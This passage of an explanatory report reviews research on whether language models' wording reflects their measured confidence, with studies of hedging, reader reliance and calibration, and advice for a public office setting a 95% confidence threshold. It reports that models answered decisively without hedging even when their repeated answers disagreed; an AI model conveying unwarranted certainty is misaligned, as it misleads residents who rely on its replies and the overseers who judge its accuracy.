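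The researchers tested two GPT and three Gemini models on two sets of factual questions. With a plain prompt, none of the models hedged, even when their repeated answers disagreed. When the prompt told them to hedge if they were uncertain, some did, but their hedging was only weakly related to how much their answers varied. The models hedged some answers that they repeated consistently and did not hedge others that the next attempt might have contradicted.

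To compare models, Yona and colleagues averaged faithfulness as if every level of confidence from 0 to 1 were equally common. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. With the plain prompt, models scored from 0.52 to 0.57, and the highest score with any prompt was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra.

However, a model can score well on this scale even if its wording doesn't help readers tell which answers to check. A model that made every answer sound 50% likely would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, more than any model in the test. ECE has the same weakness, which is why model B could score 0 by giving every answer 70% confidence. The weak match between hedges and repeated answers is therefore better evidence than the scores.

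*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without an instruction to express uncertainty, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple instructions for each set. Liu and colleagues also found that decisiveness scores from the earlier method correlated at only 0.21 with people's ratings of hedging phrases, compared with 0.67 for their own method. The low correlation casts doubt on the exact figures from 2024, but not on the finding that models with a plain prompt didn't hedge.

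Their results are also relevant to the supplier's "calibration error 4%". If models with a low ECE also worded their answers faithfully, faithfulness and ECE would have a strong negative correlation. For the 16 models, the correlation across the sets of questions ranged from −0.31 to 0.58, and it was negative for only two.

Some techniques for improving calibration made faithfulness worse. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with one technique and to 0.21 with another. Temperature scaling, a simpler technique, did much less harm and sometimes helped. A supplier's work to lower the ECE may therefore do nothing for residents who see only the text.

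### How readers judge plain statements

In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw questions about obscure capital cities and the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's". They chose between relying on the answer and looking it up. They relied on both firmly phrased answers and plain statements nearly 90% of the time, but looked up about 90% of the hedged answers. Readers apparently take the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty, so a model that never hedges conveys high confidence in every answer.

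Early mistakes can have lasting effects. In a longer version of the game, new groups of 25 played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had decided well. One group saw five wrong answers in confident wording during the first 20 rounds, while another saw five right answers in hesitant wording. In the rounds where wording matched correctness, the first group made the right decision 86% of the time and the second 98%. The groups were small and nothing real was at stake, but if a service starts with confident errors, users may misread its wording even after it improves.

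*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap using complete answers from real models. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers took the model's own confidence from token probabilities. For short answers, they used the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true or false. The table shows the AUROC for each kind of confidence, which measures how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

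| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which answers were wrong, but most of it didn't reach the readers. Readers' estimates also had a much higher ECE, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Readers would probably overestimate less on an ordinary mix of questions with fewer doubtful answers.

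Longer explanations made this worse, because readers trusted the answers more but were no better at telling which were right. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones 34. Readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations, compared with 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". The office could therefore raise residents' trust by asking the model for longer replies, without making those replies more accurate.

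### Tying the wording to the measured confidence

Steyvers and colleagues also tried a remedy that the office could copy. Their rule uses two thresholds to choose the wording:

- "I am not sure" if the model's confidence is at or below the lower threshold.
- "I am somewhat sure" if it is between the two.
- "I am sure" if it is above the upper one.

The researchers simulated the rule instead of running it live. They took an experiment in which participants had seen all three kinds of wording regardless of the model's confidence, and kept only the estimates where the wording matched that confidence. In this subset, participants' calibration and discrimination both improved, though their calibration error generally stayed higher than the model's.

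However, participants didn't answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately, because they knew too little to correct the model. Across these experiments, when people overrode the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A resident who reads "I'm not sure" likewise needs another way to get the answer, such as a caseworker's phone number.

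Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Some also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which answered four of the eight correctly. In two groups, half the replies began with a hedge, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

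| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The differences between the first two rows are statistically significant, while those between the first and third are not. (The "No AI" group never saw the AI's answers, so its 58.4% is the share that matched them by chance or through people's own research.)

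Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong. First-person hedges seem to have made people more careful in general. People who saw them were right on 73.6% of the questions without a hedge and 75.7% of those with one, compared with 63.9% for people who never saw a hedge.

Hedges are far more useful when they follow a confidence signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. Almost any extra caution helps when an AI is wrong half the time, but the office's replies should be right much more often. If 95 of 100 replies are right and the model hedges a random 50, residents who check those 50 will find two or three errors and waste their time on the rest. Model C from the earlier example gave 40 answers 40% confidence and got 27 of them wrong, so hedging those 40 would mark 27 of its 30 errors.

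They also can't help with errors that the signal misses. If the model gives last year's income limit in all ten samples, a rule based on sampling agreement would add "I am sure" to the wrong figure, which could make a resident even less likely to check it.

People who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the system at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none. A supplier may therefore have a commercial reason to avoid such hedges, even if they help people get the right answer.

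### What newer models do

Recent work has focused more on the confidence models state when asked than on their ordinary wording. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models for their confidence on 200 questions. Two had a better Brier score than the human tester, and Claude Opus 4.6 clearly gave higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. But newer models weren't always better calibrated, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Michael and colleagues also asked for explicit figures, so neither study shows whether a resident who doesn't ask will see any sign of doubt.

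The evidence on ordinary wording is older. The two API models in *MetaFaith*, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are well behind the models suppliers sell today. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites findings from 2025 that models tend to favor decisive answers over hedged ones, and that further training can improve their hedging. Developers may have used such training since, so the office shouldn't assume either that a current model never hedges or that its hedges can be trusted.

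Better system prompts may help without any training. Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts that tell another model to reflect on how sure it is and express this in its answer. These prompts raised faithfulness by up to 61%, and people preferred the resulting replies to those from a simple instruction in 83% of comparisons. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists this method alongside RLMF, a newer one that uses reinforcement learning for the same purpose. Constant hedging can also raise the faithfulness score, so the office would need to check that the hedges fall mainly on wrong answers.

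The office could do so by showing a few hundred replies to people who don't know the rules and asking them how likely each one is to be right. Caseworkers would mark the same replies right or wrong, and the office could then calculate ECE and AUROC from the readers' estimates. Comparing these figures with the supplier's would show how much of the measured confidence the wording conveys.

### When software uses the confidence

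Software can compare a number with a threshold, as the office plans to do with its 95% rule, without having to interpret the reply's tone. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that token probabilities, stated confidence and hedging aren't interchangeable. A good score therefore supports the rule only if the office's developer requests the same signal that the supplier tested.

In an invented example, the supplier calculated its 4% figure from token probabilities. On 400 test replies, 240 had a probability of 95% or more, and 12 of those (5%) were wrong. The office's API doesn't return token probabilities, so the developer asks the model to state a percentage instead. Now 360 of the 400 replies pass the 95% threshold, and 54 of those (15%) are wrong. The model and the threshold are the same, but the replies sent to residents would be wrong three times as often as the managers can tolerate.

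Even the same kind of confidence signal can change with the form of the request. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation attributes it to them rather than to the user. If the supplier asked for confidence in a follow-up message and the office's developer pastes the answer into a new request, the two may get different figures for the same reply. The developer should copy the supplier's request exactly or measure the error rate again. The software also needs a rule for replies without a usable confidence figure, and the safe choice is to send them to a caseworker.

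The confidence figure can also get lost between systems. If one model drafts a reply and passes only the text to an agent that updates a resident's file, the agent has no more information about the draft's confidence than a human reader would. The developer has to pass the figure along with the text and program the software to stop the update when the figure is low.

If the 95% rule works, the replies residents receive are correct about 95% of the time, and plain wording suits those fairly well. Caseworkers get the doubtful replies, which may sound just as fluent. The office should therefore display the measured confidence next to each reply it holds back, or caseworkers will have to judge the least reliable replies by their wording alone.
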